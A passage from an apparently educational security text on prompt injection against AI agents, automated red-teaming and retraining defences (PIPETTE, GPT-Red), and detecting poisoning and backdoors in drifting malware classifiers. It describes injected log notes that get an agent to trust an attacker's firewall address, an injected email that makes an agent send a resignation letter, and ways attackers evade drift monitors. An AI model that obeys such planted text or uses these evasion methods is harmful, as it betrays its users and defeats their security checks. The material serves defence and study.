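Tenet says the attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Anthropic's Claude Code agent on the setup Cloudflare recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). Tenet sells protection against such attacks. If the figure comes from only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with those for the Claude models in LogJack. Tenet's researchers used one AI agent to build an attack that another would accept, while Shah gave every model the same fixed text. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, and a later section covers them and how models are trained to resist them.

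### False evidence without instructions

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. For example, the attacker could add a false log entry saying that an infected machine has already been cleaned. A filter that looks for instructions would find nothing to remove, but an agent that accepts the entry as true may stop investigating.

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) call this adversarial task contamination. They give a false log entry of this kind as an example but don't test one. Their experiments used Capture the Flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberately weak website to recover a hidden string. They added false clues to the site's pages, including decoy addresses and fake signs of success, without changing the weakness or the solution.

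Six models recovered 41% of the flags on the original challenges. The researchers then tested the three strongest locally run models with 14 false clues, one at a time, and reported results for the five challenges that models had solved most often. They also tested GPT-5 with the five clues that had harmed performance most.

Agents that still solved a challenge typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Gemma-4 31B solved one challenge every time, but a page with a false sign of success increased the turns it needed from about 10 to 49. DeepSeek-V4 solved another challenge in all five trials with no planted clue, but in only two with the same kind of page. GPT-OSS 120B was the most affected model, and decoys that redirected its search reduced its successes by between half and two thirds.

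All three local models often visited decoys, and the effect depended on what they did next. DeepSeek visited decoys in 57% of runs and solved 87% of those, about the same as when it avoided them. GPT-OSS solved 28% of the runs in which it visited a decoy and 65% of the others. It spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, while the other two models spent about four. Part of the gap between GPT-OSS's solve rates may arise because an agent that is already struggling is more likely to follow a decoy.

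Some of the most damaging clues also suggested actions, such as checking an administrator page, which makes them similar to prompt injection. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that false clues waste an agent's time than that they change the final result. Each combination had only five trials, and the researchers ran no significance tests and no control with harmless added text. They also did not warn the agents about possible deception.

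A separate program checked each flag an agent submitted and alerted the agent to fakes. A SOC assistant rarely has such a check. It may wrongly report that an incident is over, and nobody will find out until the attacker returns. Golinelli and colleagues suggest requiring independent evidence before an agent accepts success or changes its goal, though they haven't tested this. For the false log entry, the software could check the company's ticketing system for a matching repair, as long as the attacker can't write to that system too.

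### Separating evidence from instructions

Pandey and Bhujang's study used tags to tell the model to keep evidence and instructions apart. Software can do part of this before the model receives anything. Because the fields that outsiders can write are known, software can label each field with its source. It can also check values such as addresses, times and status codes against their expected formats, which would catch a sentence written in place of an IP address.

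One option for free text is to replace a web request with the results of fixed checks, such as "matches a SQL injection rule", and keep the original for a human analyst. This keeps planted commands and forged end markers out of the model's input. But it also leaves out details that no rule covers, and interpreting unfamiliar text is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

There is some evidence that cleaning logs based on their structure can block attacks hidden in them. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Pasquini and colleagues manipulated the telemetry (automatic records of how systems behave) given to IT operations agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their attacks succeeded about 90% of the time and evaded three injection detectors. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cleaning telemetry based on its structure blocked attacks of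 this kind without harming normal performance. False values in valid formats are harder to handle. For example, an attacker who makes 500 failed logins under a colleague's username creates records that are accurate but point to the wrong person.

### One poisoned entry in two designs

Suppose an attacker tries SQL injection on a company's customer portal and puts a note that imitates a company procedure in the request's User-Agent field. According to the note, the traffic is part of an approved security test, and the standard response is to add the sender's address to the firewall's list of trusted addresses. The portal blocks the request, logs it and raises an alert.

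The table follows this entry through two assistants. The model accepts the false note in both.

| Stage | Assistant with write access | Read-only assistant with checked proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the log | Software puts the whole entry in the prompt | Software marks the User-Agent as text from an outsider |
| Investigation | The model searches related logs | The model searches related logs |
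| Decision | The model calls the firewall tool | The model has no firewall tool, so it submits a proposed change |
| Fixed rules | None | A rule looks for an approved change in the company's records, finds none and rejects the proposal |
| Human review | An analyst later receives a summary describing an approved test | An analyst receives the rejected proposal beside the original request |
| Result | The firewall trusts the attacker and the alert is closed | The firewall is unchanged and the alert stays open |

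The rule can reject the change without recognising the injection. It checks a record that the attacker can't edit, so better wording in the log doesn't help the attacker.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for network operations agents by running 80 attack scenarios on each of three small models, for a total of 240 trials. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of trials. Marking untrusted text reduced this to 18.3%, and a second model call that judged each proposed action without seeing the untrusted text reduced it to 10%.

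Blocking the configuration tool reduced unsafe actions to 5%, but it also blocked every legitimate change. A more precise rule allowed a change only if trusted records confirmed the approval, time, device, tool and exact content. This rule let through no unsafe actions in 240 attack trials and allowed every approved change. This result follows largely from the assumption that attackers can't alter the approval records. The test covered one action at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a safe search returns more planted text.

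An agent with read-only access could still send out stolen data by putting it in a web address it requests, so read-only access should limit the agent's searches to approved internal sources. The software should also show links in the agent's reports as plain text, as Google's assistant now does.

These limits don't stop attackers from distorting the analysis. Nakajima found that a restricted investigator role stopped attackers from running commands through the forensic tool, but they could still hide threats or cast suspicion on harmless programs. The assistant in the table could describe the attack as an approved test, and a busy analyst might believe it. A company can reduce this risk by showing the original evidence beside the summary and not letting the assistant close alerts.

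A stricter rule would let the assistant raise an alert's priority but never lower it, much as a monotonic malware classifier ignores evidence that a file is harmless. Planted text could then cause false alarms but couldn't hide an alert that another detector had raised. However, the assistant also couldn't close false alerts, which is one of the main jobs companies want it to do. In the earlier example with 99 true and 1,000 false alerts a day, an assistant that correctly closed 80% of the false ones would leave analysts with 299 alerts instead of 1,099. But if attackers put false claims of authority in every malicious event and succeeded 15% of the time, that assistant would also close about 15 of the true alerts.

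### What the safer designs give up

The read-only assistant partly follows a principle from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). Once an agent has received untrusted input, the system should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, without relying on the model to resist the attack. The paper proposes six patterns for achieving this, each of which limits which tasks the agent can do. The table applies five of them to logs.

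| Pattern | How it could work with logs | Usefulness lost | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an analyst's question into an approved search, and the results go straight to the analyst | No summary or explanation | Mislead the analyst directly |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses all searches and actions before any log text arrives | The agent can't follow an unexpected lead | Distort the summary or the details of a planned action |
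| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each examine one entry and return a number or category | The models miss connections between entries | Change the verdict on its own entry |
| Dual model | One model with tools never receives log text, while another processes the text without tools | The model that plans can't reason about the text itself | Distort text that the software later passes on |
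| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the logs arrive, and the program processes them | A surprising result requires a new program | Distort any text that the program passes on |

The sixth pattern removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer. It mainly protects against malicious text in that request, so it helps less when the malicious text is in the logs.

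The read-only design in the earlier table restricts the model less than most of these patterns do. The model can choose its next search based on the log text it reads, which makes it more useful for investigations. But planted text can mislead its investigation, and safety depends on the rules and the person reviewing its proposals.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded human reviewers may approve unsafe actions. If the assistant made one proposal for each of the 1,099 daily alerts and each took two minutes to review, the company would need about 37 hours of review a day. Fixed rules that settled 90% of the proposals would reduce this to under four hours. An urgent response, such as disconnecting an infected laptop at night, might still have to wait for a reviewer. The company could let software disconnect a laptop automatically when another detector confirms the infection,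 but an attacker who fooled both the assistant and the detector could then cut off healthy machines.

Strict isolation weakens detection most when an intrusion is visible only across many events. A model that examines each entry separately may classify one failed login on each of 50 machines as harmless. Ordinary software can count failures by username or address and raise an alert, but only for patterns that someone anticipated.

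## Retraining a language-model agent on the attacks found against it

Restricting an agent limits the harm it can do when planted text misleads it. Model developers can also try to make the agent harder to mislead by training it on attacks, much as malware vendors retrain classifiers on evasive files. Writing enough attacks by hand would take too long, so developers use automated red-teaming, in which one language model searches for text that makes another misbehave.

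OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this loop for the Atlas browser's agent. An attacker model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model then uses these to revise the injection and try again. One planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that worked, releases the new version, and runs the attacker model against it to find more attacks.

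The agent must learn to ignore an injection in a log, for example, and still use the rest of the log. If it learns only to refuse whenever text looks suspicious, it will resist many attacks but won't finish the user's task.

### More attacks but no stronger agent

Developers often judge a red-teaming tool by how often its attacks succeed. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more successful tool also supplies better training data. The researchers ran two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Both tools use reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to produce the kinds of attack that have worked before.

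The tools attacked 560 practice tasks, each pairing a user's request with a different goal for the attacker. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and supplied 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and supplied 4,282.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate public benchmark. They used three attacks that neither copy had seen in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the parts of a conversation. The other two, TAP and GENETIC, use a language model to rewrite the injection up to about 250 times per task, based on how the agent responded. Each agent's reported result comes from whichever attack worked best.

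That attack hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the agent trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains an agent to copy the actions it took when the data contained no injection. In two of the three other settings, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was again hijacked in more tasks, but only one or two more, and in the third it was hijacked in one fewer.

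The eight-task gap is therefore the only large one. If the two agents were equally vulnerable and the results were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose ones where fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger agent, but weak evidence that it makes the agent worse.

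### Whether the attacks repeated one technique

He and colleagues think many of the attacks were rewordings of the same few techniques. For example, once a false claim that the user's task is already finished misleads the agent, a tool can earn more rewards by repeating the claim in other tasks. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of such attacks might protect the agent against only a few techniques.

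To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a list of recurring techniques, and another model rated from 0 to 1 how fully the list explained the ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score levelled off or fell after the first 50 of its 250 training steps, even though the tool kept finding successful attacks.

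Other developers have seen the same kind of repetition. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that red-teaming tools should look for distinct techniques, because developers reuse the successful attacks as training data.

It is less clear that repetition caused the eight-task gap. He et al. haven't compared their rating model with human judgements, and they don't claim that narrow coverage was the only cause. The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 54.64% compared with 60.82%, so it may have resisted some attacks because it did less. A more direct test would train agents on equal numbers of attacks, with few techniques in one set and many in the other, and compare agents that completed the same share of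 ordinary tasks.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, gives its red-teaming tool a bonus for successful attacks that use unfamiliar techniques:

bonus = s × (1 − E)

The value s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if not, and E is the rating of how fully the known techniques explain it. A successful attack that uses only known techniques gets no bonus, while one with E = 0.25 gets a bonus of 0.75. A failed attack gets nothing, so the tool can't get a bonus by writing nonsense.

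The tool writes six attacks for each task, and training compares each attack's rewards with the group's average. Suppose three of the six work, two using a familiar technique and one using a new technique rated 0.25. If only success counted, all three would score +1, meaning one standard deviation above the average. PIPETTE gives the bonus half the weight of success, so the familiar attacks score about 0.8 and the new one about 2.1. If all six attacks worked, the tool could learn nothing from success alone, but the bonus would still favour the new technique.

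PIPETTE updates its list of known techniques every 25 training steps. Without these updates, the tool could find one new technique and keep earning the bonus by repeating it. The list keeps old techniques so that the tool can't earn the bonus again by returning to them.

PIPETTE's tool succeeded on 70.54% of the practice tasks with Qwen3-4B and supplied 8,299 attacks. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful attack hijacked each agent.

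| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Retraining on PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest agent in every row. But PIPETTE's collection was also the largest for both models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Variety still seems the better explanation. For Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE supplied only 16% more attacks than PISmith, yet the number of hijacked tasks in the first row fell from 19 to 8.

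Wallace and colleagues encouraged varied attacks by training their attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt its attacks to each defender.

### Checking actions against the user's request

Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest hijack rates in the table, but it made the agents less useful. Training Llama this way on PIPETTE's attacks reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed from 40.21% to 29.90%. Because of this loss, He and colleagues designed a training method meant to preserve the agent's ability to complete tasks.

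Before each action, the agent must check in its written reasoning whether the latest data contains any instruction or attempt to redirect the task, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user has authorised. The agent can take details for that goal from the data, but only the user can authorise a new goal. If a user asks for a summary of failed logins and a log entry contains an instruction to change the firewall, the agent should reject the firewall call and finish the summary.

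The basic training reward is

reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that ignores an injection but stops before finishing scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. The reward doesn't tell the agent which part of its response went wrong.

PIPETTE therefore also scores each token, or piece of text, that the agent writes. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so the software can calculate how likely the agent would have been to write the same token under two opposite instructions:

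token score = log [ P(token if told to ignore the injection) / P(token if told to obey it) ]

With the natural logarithm, a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 under the two instructions scores about 1.8, and a token with equal probabilities scores 0. Training reinforces tokens with high scores. The next table shows the effect of adding each part of the method to Qwen3-4B, with PIPETTE's attacks as training data.

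| Training | Hijacked by ChatInject | User's task completed under ChatInject | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Basic reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The basic reward caused most of the drop in hijacking. The two checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task during an attack, and the token scores did most to restore its performance on ordinary tasks.

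The second check applies to tool calls, so it may do less against planted text that only makes a SOC assistant leave an attack out of its summary. The results also may not carry over to an assistant that works with security logs, because AgentDojo's tasks involve office work, Slack messages, travel and banking.

### Success after repeated adaptation

He and colleagues compared the complete system with two earlier defences that also train the model, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. In the table below, the fixed-attack column averages the results of five attacks, each tried on 420 tasks. The adaptive column gives the results of GENETIC, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, on the 40 hard tasks.

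| Model | Defence | Hijacked by fixed attacks | Hijacked by adaptive attack, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.48% | 7 | 40.21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 5 | 29.90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 1 | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.71% | 28 | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 12 | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 2 | 92.78% |
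| GPT-OSS-20B | Developer's own training | 47.29% | 37 | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 4 | 49.48% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE both have hijack rates of about 0.5% under the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack hijacks 12 tasks with SecOPD and 2 with PIPETTE. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results could not tell which defence was better.

PIPETTE's results are uncertain because the adaptive test had only 40 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, the 4 hijacks would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. The test also used a small attacker model, with 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the two checks could write injections that present the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task.

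PromptGuard, a classifier that screens incoming data for injections, is a useful comparison because it protects an agent without retraining it. This table gives results for Qwen3-4B against fixed attacks.

| Defence | Hijacked by ChatInject | User's task completed under ChatInject | Hijacked, average of five attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 33.29% | 61.86% |
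| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 10.29% | 63.92% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 0.48% | 64.95% |

In the 420 ChatInject tests, PromptGuard prevented five more hijacks than PIPETTE, but the agent completed 176 fewer of the users' tasks. PromptGuard discards a tool's entire response if it flags any part of it. An intruder could exploit this, much as GuardBreaker exploits guardrails, by adding an obvious injection to a log entry they want a SOC assistant to miss.

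PromptGuard did much worse against some other attacks, one of which hijacked the agent in 31% of tests. The commercial guardrails that missed nearly all injections in cloud logs had a similar weakness. He et al. didn't test PromptGuard against TAP or GENETIC, so its performance against an attacker who adapts is unknown.

### What a fair test needs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences with near-perfect results against fixed or weak attacks usually failed against well-resourced attackers who adapted to them. A fair test of a retrained agent should therefore include techniques absent from its training data. Rewording known attacks isn't enough, because the agent may have learned to resist those techniques in any wording.

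OpenAI's GPT-5.6 performed very differently depending on the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which summarises research by Wallace and colleagues, the model failed on only 0.05% of direct injections written by GPT-Red, the attacker that had also supplied its training data. Wallace and colleagues ran a harder test with indirect injections. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. In these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but the 0.05% figure is clearly a poor guide to how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

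The test report should also state the attack budget, including how many attempts the attacker gets, which model writes the attacks and what feedback it receives. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 250 attempts would succeed about 71% of the time.

PIPETTE's agents did much better than this against adaptive attacks, so the attempts evidently weren't independent. A success rate for single attempts can't by itself show whether they are. TAP and GENETIC had access to every tool call and its result, which an outsider attacking a company's assistant usually doesn't have without a private copy of the model.

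An agent's usefulness should be measured both with no attack and during one. With PromptGuard, the agent completed 63.92% of tasks when there was no attack but only 16.19% under ChatInject. Testers should also report how often the agent completes the user's task alongside how often it completes the attacker's, because it can complete both. Under GENETIC on Qwen3.6-27B, for example, SecOPD's agent completed slightly more of the users' tasks than PIPETTE's agent did, but it was hijacked six times as often.

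Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that companies buying an agent ask the vendor how many distinct techniques it tested, how the agent performed against hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its work. The vendor can't answer these questions with only the number of successful attacks found in testing.

### Retraining quickly when some attacks will still work

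OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", yet argues for a process of finding attacks and quickly retraining the agent against them. Its internal attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it may find a technique before they do. When OpenAI sees real attackers using a technique, it can add that to the process too.

Even an incomplete fix can prevent many attacks. Suppose attackers try a new technique 1,000 times a day and it works 2% of the time, for 20 successes a day. If the vendor waits 180 days to retrain, about as long as Cylance waited between model updates, the technique succeeds 3,600 times. If the vendor retrains after a week and blocks 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the total over the same period is

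(7 × 20) + (173 × 2) = 486

Attackers will look for other techniques, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. But finding one would take time, and the vendor would have another chance to find it first.

PIPETTE has completed only one round of finding attacks and retraining on them, so it can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining. He et al. suspect a second round may be difficult because the red-teaming tool would start with too few successes to learn from. Wallace et al. avoid this by training the attacker and defender at the same time, so the attacker improves as the defender does. In their controlled experiments, this produced stronger defenders than training against an attacker that didn't learn.

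Frequent retraining leaves less time to check whether an update has made the agent less useful. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models on attacks without noticeably harming their other abilities, though they say this takes deliberate effort. OpenAI also reports no loss of normal capabilities in GPT-5.6. But both companies were assessing their own models, and the agents that He and colleagues trained with standard methods all became less useful.

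Retraining also does little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A single change to a firewall could let an intruder in before the vendor knows the attack technique exists. Shi and colleagues conclude that training on attacks isn't enough by itself and recommend defences at every layer of the system around the model.

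## Detecting that a changing model has been compromised

Each retraining produces a model that behaves differently from the last one, and the company has to decide whether an attacker caused any of the difference. Any unexplained change in a static system is suspicious, but an adaptive defence is meant to change, so change alone does not show an attack. If a malware classifier starts passing a file it used to block, it may have learned from a corrected label or from files an attacker planted.

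### Four signals

A defender can look for signs of an attack in four places. Each has innocent explanations, and each can miss some attacks.

| Signal | How to check it | Innocent cause | Attack it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Compare new items with the training data | New software or a new malware family | Planted files that look ordinary |
| Altered outputs | Compare verdicts with an older model's | Better training data | A backdoor whose trigger has not appeared yet |
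| Lower accuracy on known items | Run labelled test items through each new version | The model no longer recognises obsolete malware | A backdoor that affects none of the test items |
| Unexpected changes to data, code or model files | Compare them with approved records | A legitimate fix that nobody recorded | Poisoned files that arrived through normal channels |

Inputs can look normal while accuracy falls. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new malware family whose features look like those of harmless apps. The classifier misses the family even if no feature has become more or less common. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this kind of drift as harder to observe and more damaging than a change in how often familiar behaviour occurs.

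Monitoring the error rate would reveal such a change, but it requires correct labels soon after each verdict. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that malware labels usually arrive late. Many drift detectors for malware therefore examine the files themselves.

### Measuring how unusual a file is

Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent, a system that decides whether to trust each of a classifier's verdicts. It compares the new file with reference files of the class that the classifier chose. A nonconformity measure gives every file a score α, which is higher for more unusual files. In a random forest, for example, α can be the share of decision trees that disagree with the verdict. Transcendent then calculates the conformal p-value, the share of reference files that are at least as unusual as the new one:

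p = (number of reference files with α ≥ α_new) / (number of reference files)

When the classifier labels a file harmless, Transcendent compares it with a reference set of harmless files and calculates p, the fraction of them that are at least as unusual as the new file. If 40 of 100 reference files are, p is 0.40 and the verdict seems reliable. If only 4 are, p is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, Transcendent then rejects the verdict and holds the file for further analysis.

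The researchers tested Transcendent on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They used apps from 2014 to train a linear classifier and set the thresholds, choosing those that gave the best F1 on accepted verdicts while rejecting fewer than 15% of the calibration apps. They then tested the system month by month on apps from the next four years.

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. Two versions of Transcendent kept F1 on accepted verdicts above 0.8 for two years. A third version trained ten models, each with its own reference set, and accepted a verdict only if most of them accepted it. Over four years, F1 on its accepted verdicts averaged 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the same classifier without rejection. Using the classifier's own probabilities to reject verdicts raised the average only from about 0.46 to 0.53.

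The system held about 26 apps a day to achieve these gains. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so the workload was manageable. All the malware held by the first two versions would otherwise have evaded the classifier. F1 does not count harmless apps that the classifier correctly passes, so this result does not show how many of those apps the system held unnecessarily.

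Rejections increased as the classifier became outdated, and Barbero and colleagues recommend treating such a rise as a sign that the model is deteriorating. A company can use the rise to decide when to investigate or retrain, but not to determine whether an attacker is responsible.

### Learning a better measure of distance

Measures of how unusual a file is can work badly when files have thousands of features. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by training a neural network to reduce each file to a few numbers. The network learns to place files of the same class close together and files of different classes further apart, and to reconstruct the original features from those numbers.

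CADE then finds the centre of each class and measures a new file's distance from it. For class i, the anomaly score is

A_i = |d_i − median distance in class i| / MAD_i

where d_i is the new file's distance from the centre, and MAD_i is based on the median absolute deviation, the robust measure of spread that ANTIDOTE used. If the files in a class have a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.2, a new file at a distance of 3 scores 5. CADE flags a file as drifting if it scores above 3.5 for every class.

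To test CADE, the researchers left one malware family or type of network attack out of the training data and checked whether CADE could detect it. They repeated this for eight Android malware families and three network attacks.

| Method | Average F1, Android malware | Average F1, network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Transcend, the forerunner of Transcendent | 0.80 | 0.65 |
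| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Barbero and colleagues object that the CADE paper compares CADE with a version of their method that used an arbitrary nonconformity measure and no calibrated thresholds. The size of CADE's lead may therefore be a poor guide to how it would compare with a well-configured Transcendent.

CADE also did well on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon. After training on 10 families, it detected samples from 153 of 160 new families, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 training families, F1 fell to 0.87, largely because new variants of known families looked more unusual than samples from some new families.

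CADE also identifies the features that make a file unusual, which could help an analyst find out why. For one Android sample, it selected 42 features, many related to reading and sending text messages. This matched outside reports that the malware secretly signed victims up to paid text services. An analyst could also use these features to notice that many unusual files labelled harmless share an odd set of values, but Yang, Guo and colleagues did not test CADE on poisoned data.

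### Whether drift detectors can recognise poisoning

None of the drift detectors described here distinguishes poisoning from ordinary change, because they measure how far data or predictions have shifted, and both can cause a shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) similarly criticises existing methods for classifying drift by statistical differences or by the model's behaviour, and proposes classifying it by what changed in the process that generated the data. But a category such as "the relationship between features and labels changed" could still include both an attack and an ordinary change.

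*Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. Its drift detector, EDDM, monitors the model's prediction errors. Only a small share of its alarms coincided with poisoning, and the paper warns against treating a drift alarm as proof of an attack.

Base rates make that warning more important. Suppose legitimate changes trigger a drift alarm in 10 weeks of every year, and a poisoning attack happens once every two years and always triggers one. Only 0.5 of the 10.5 alarms expected each year, or about 5%, would come from an attack.

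Some poisoning will trigger no alarm. Abrupt drift is the easiest kind to detect, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), so an attacker who poisons a model gradually has an advantage. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that data can also drift in patterns that commonly used detectors miss.

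Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware classifier paired with a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent. An analyst examined the 500 files the detector ranked most unusual, out of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. To succeed, the attacker's malware had to get past the classifier and stay out of those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and could only increase feature values.

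Large changes to the malware fooled the classifier best, but they could reduce the attack's overall success against CADE because they produced feature values unlike any in the training data. Large changes designed to fool a classifier could work better against Transcendent, which measured distance from the decision boundary and so treated a file far on the harmless side as typical even if it didn't resemble any real program. An attacker who knows how a monitor defines "unusual" can choose changes to suit that definition.

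### Canary sets

A canary set consists of labelled test items that the company keeps out of training and runs against every new model version. The "golden" set that Bursztein recommended for spam filters is an example. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 files that it knows are malicious, and its classifier normally detects 98% of such files. It should miss about 20, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 4.4

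If detection falls to 95%, the classifier will miss about 50 files, nearly seven standard deviations more than usual. The next table shows how often the vendor would notice a fall in detection if it set an alarm at 34 misses and drew a fresh random sample of known malware for each test.

| True detection rate | Expected misses | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 97% | 30 | 25% |
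| 96% | 40 | 85% |
| 95% | 50 | 99% |

The canary set is unlikely to reveal a narrow backdoor. If the backdoor affects one malicious file in 10,000, it adds only about 0.1 expected misses, and there is a 90% chance that the set contains no affected file. A larger set barely helps, because random variation in the number of misses grows too. The vendor would need about 18 million known malicious files for the expected extra misses to exceed three standard deviations of that variation.

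The vendor can remove much of this random variation by running the same files through the old and new versions of the model, and can then examine every file that the new version has started to miss. A single file could expose a backdoor this way, but only if it contains the trigger. An attacker who plans to add the trigger to future malware has no reason to put it in a file the vendor already knows.

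The set should also include harmless files and files designed to resemble known attacks. A vendor that counts only missed malware would overlook an attack like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which made the filter catch more spam while blocking legitimate mail. Adding text from popular games to known malware would test for the weakness in CylancePROTECT. But an attacker can choose a method the set doesn't cover, and old canaries gradually stop representing current malware. If the vendor replaces them with files from a shared platform, the attacker may supply some of the replacements.

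### Comparison with a frozen model

Bursztein advises comparing a new classifier's verdicts with the old one's. This also works with an older model that the company keeps unchanged. The comparison covers far more files than a canary set and needs no labels until the two models disagree. Most disagreements will be harmless or even improvements, so the company has to decide which ones to examine.

For example, two versions might disagree on 5,000 of a million files a day, including 20 malicious files that exploit a new backdoor. If analysts can examine 80 of the 5,000, chosen at random, they have about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only 1,000 of the disagreements are files that the old model blocked and the new one passes, choosing from those raises the chance to about 80%. One file might not reveal the backdoor, but several with the same odd features would be good reason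 to investigate.

The method fails if the old model has the same backdoor, because both versions will pass the attacker's files. It also misses malware that the old model never detected. The company might choose an older copy to avoid the backdoor, but that copy's verdicts will differ more from the new model's for reasons unrelated to an attack.

Comparing an anomaly detector with an older copy helps reveal gradual poisoning. If an attacker moves the detector's centre by 0.02 radii a week, it barely differs from the previous week's copy, but after 50 weeks the centre has moved a full radius. Legitimate traffic could have caused the same movement, so the company still needs to find out which data moved the centre.

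### Detecting repeated probing

Software can look for an attacker who keeps altering a file and resubmitting it until it passes. It computes a fingerprint of each submission, using a method that gives similar files similar fingerprints, and counts the close matches the same account has recently submitted. A series of near-identical files is particularly suspicious if it ends when the verdict changes from malicious to harmless.

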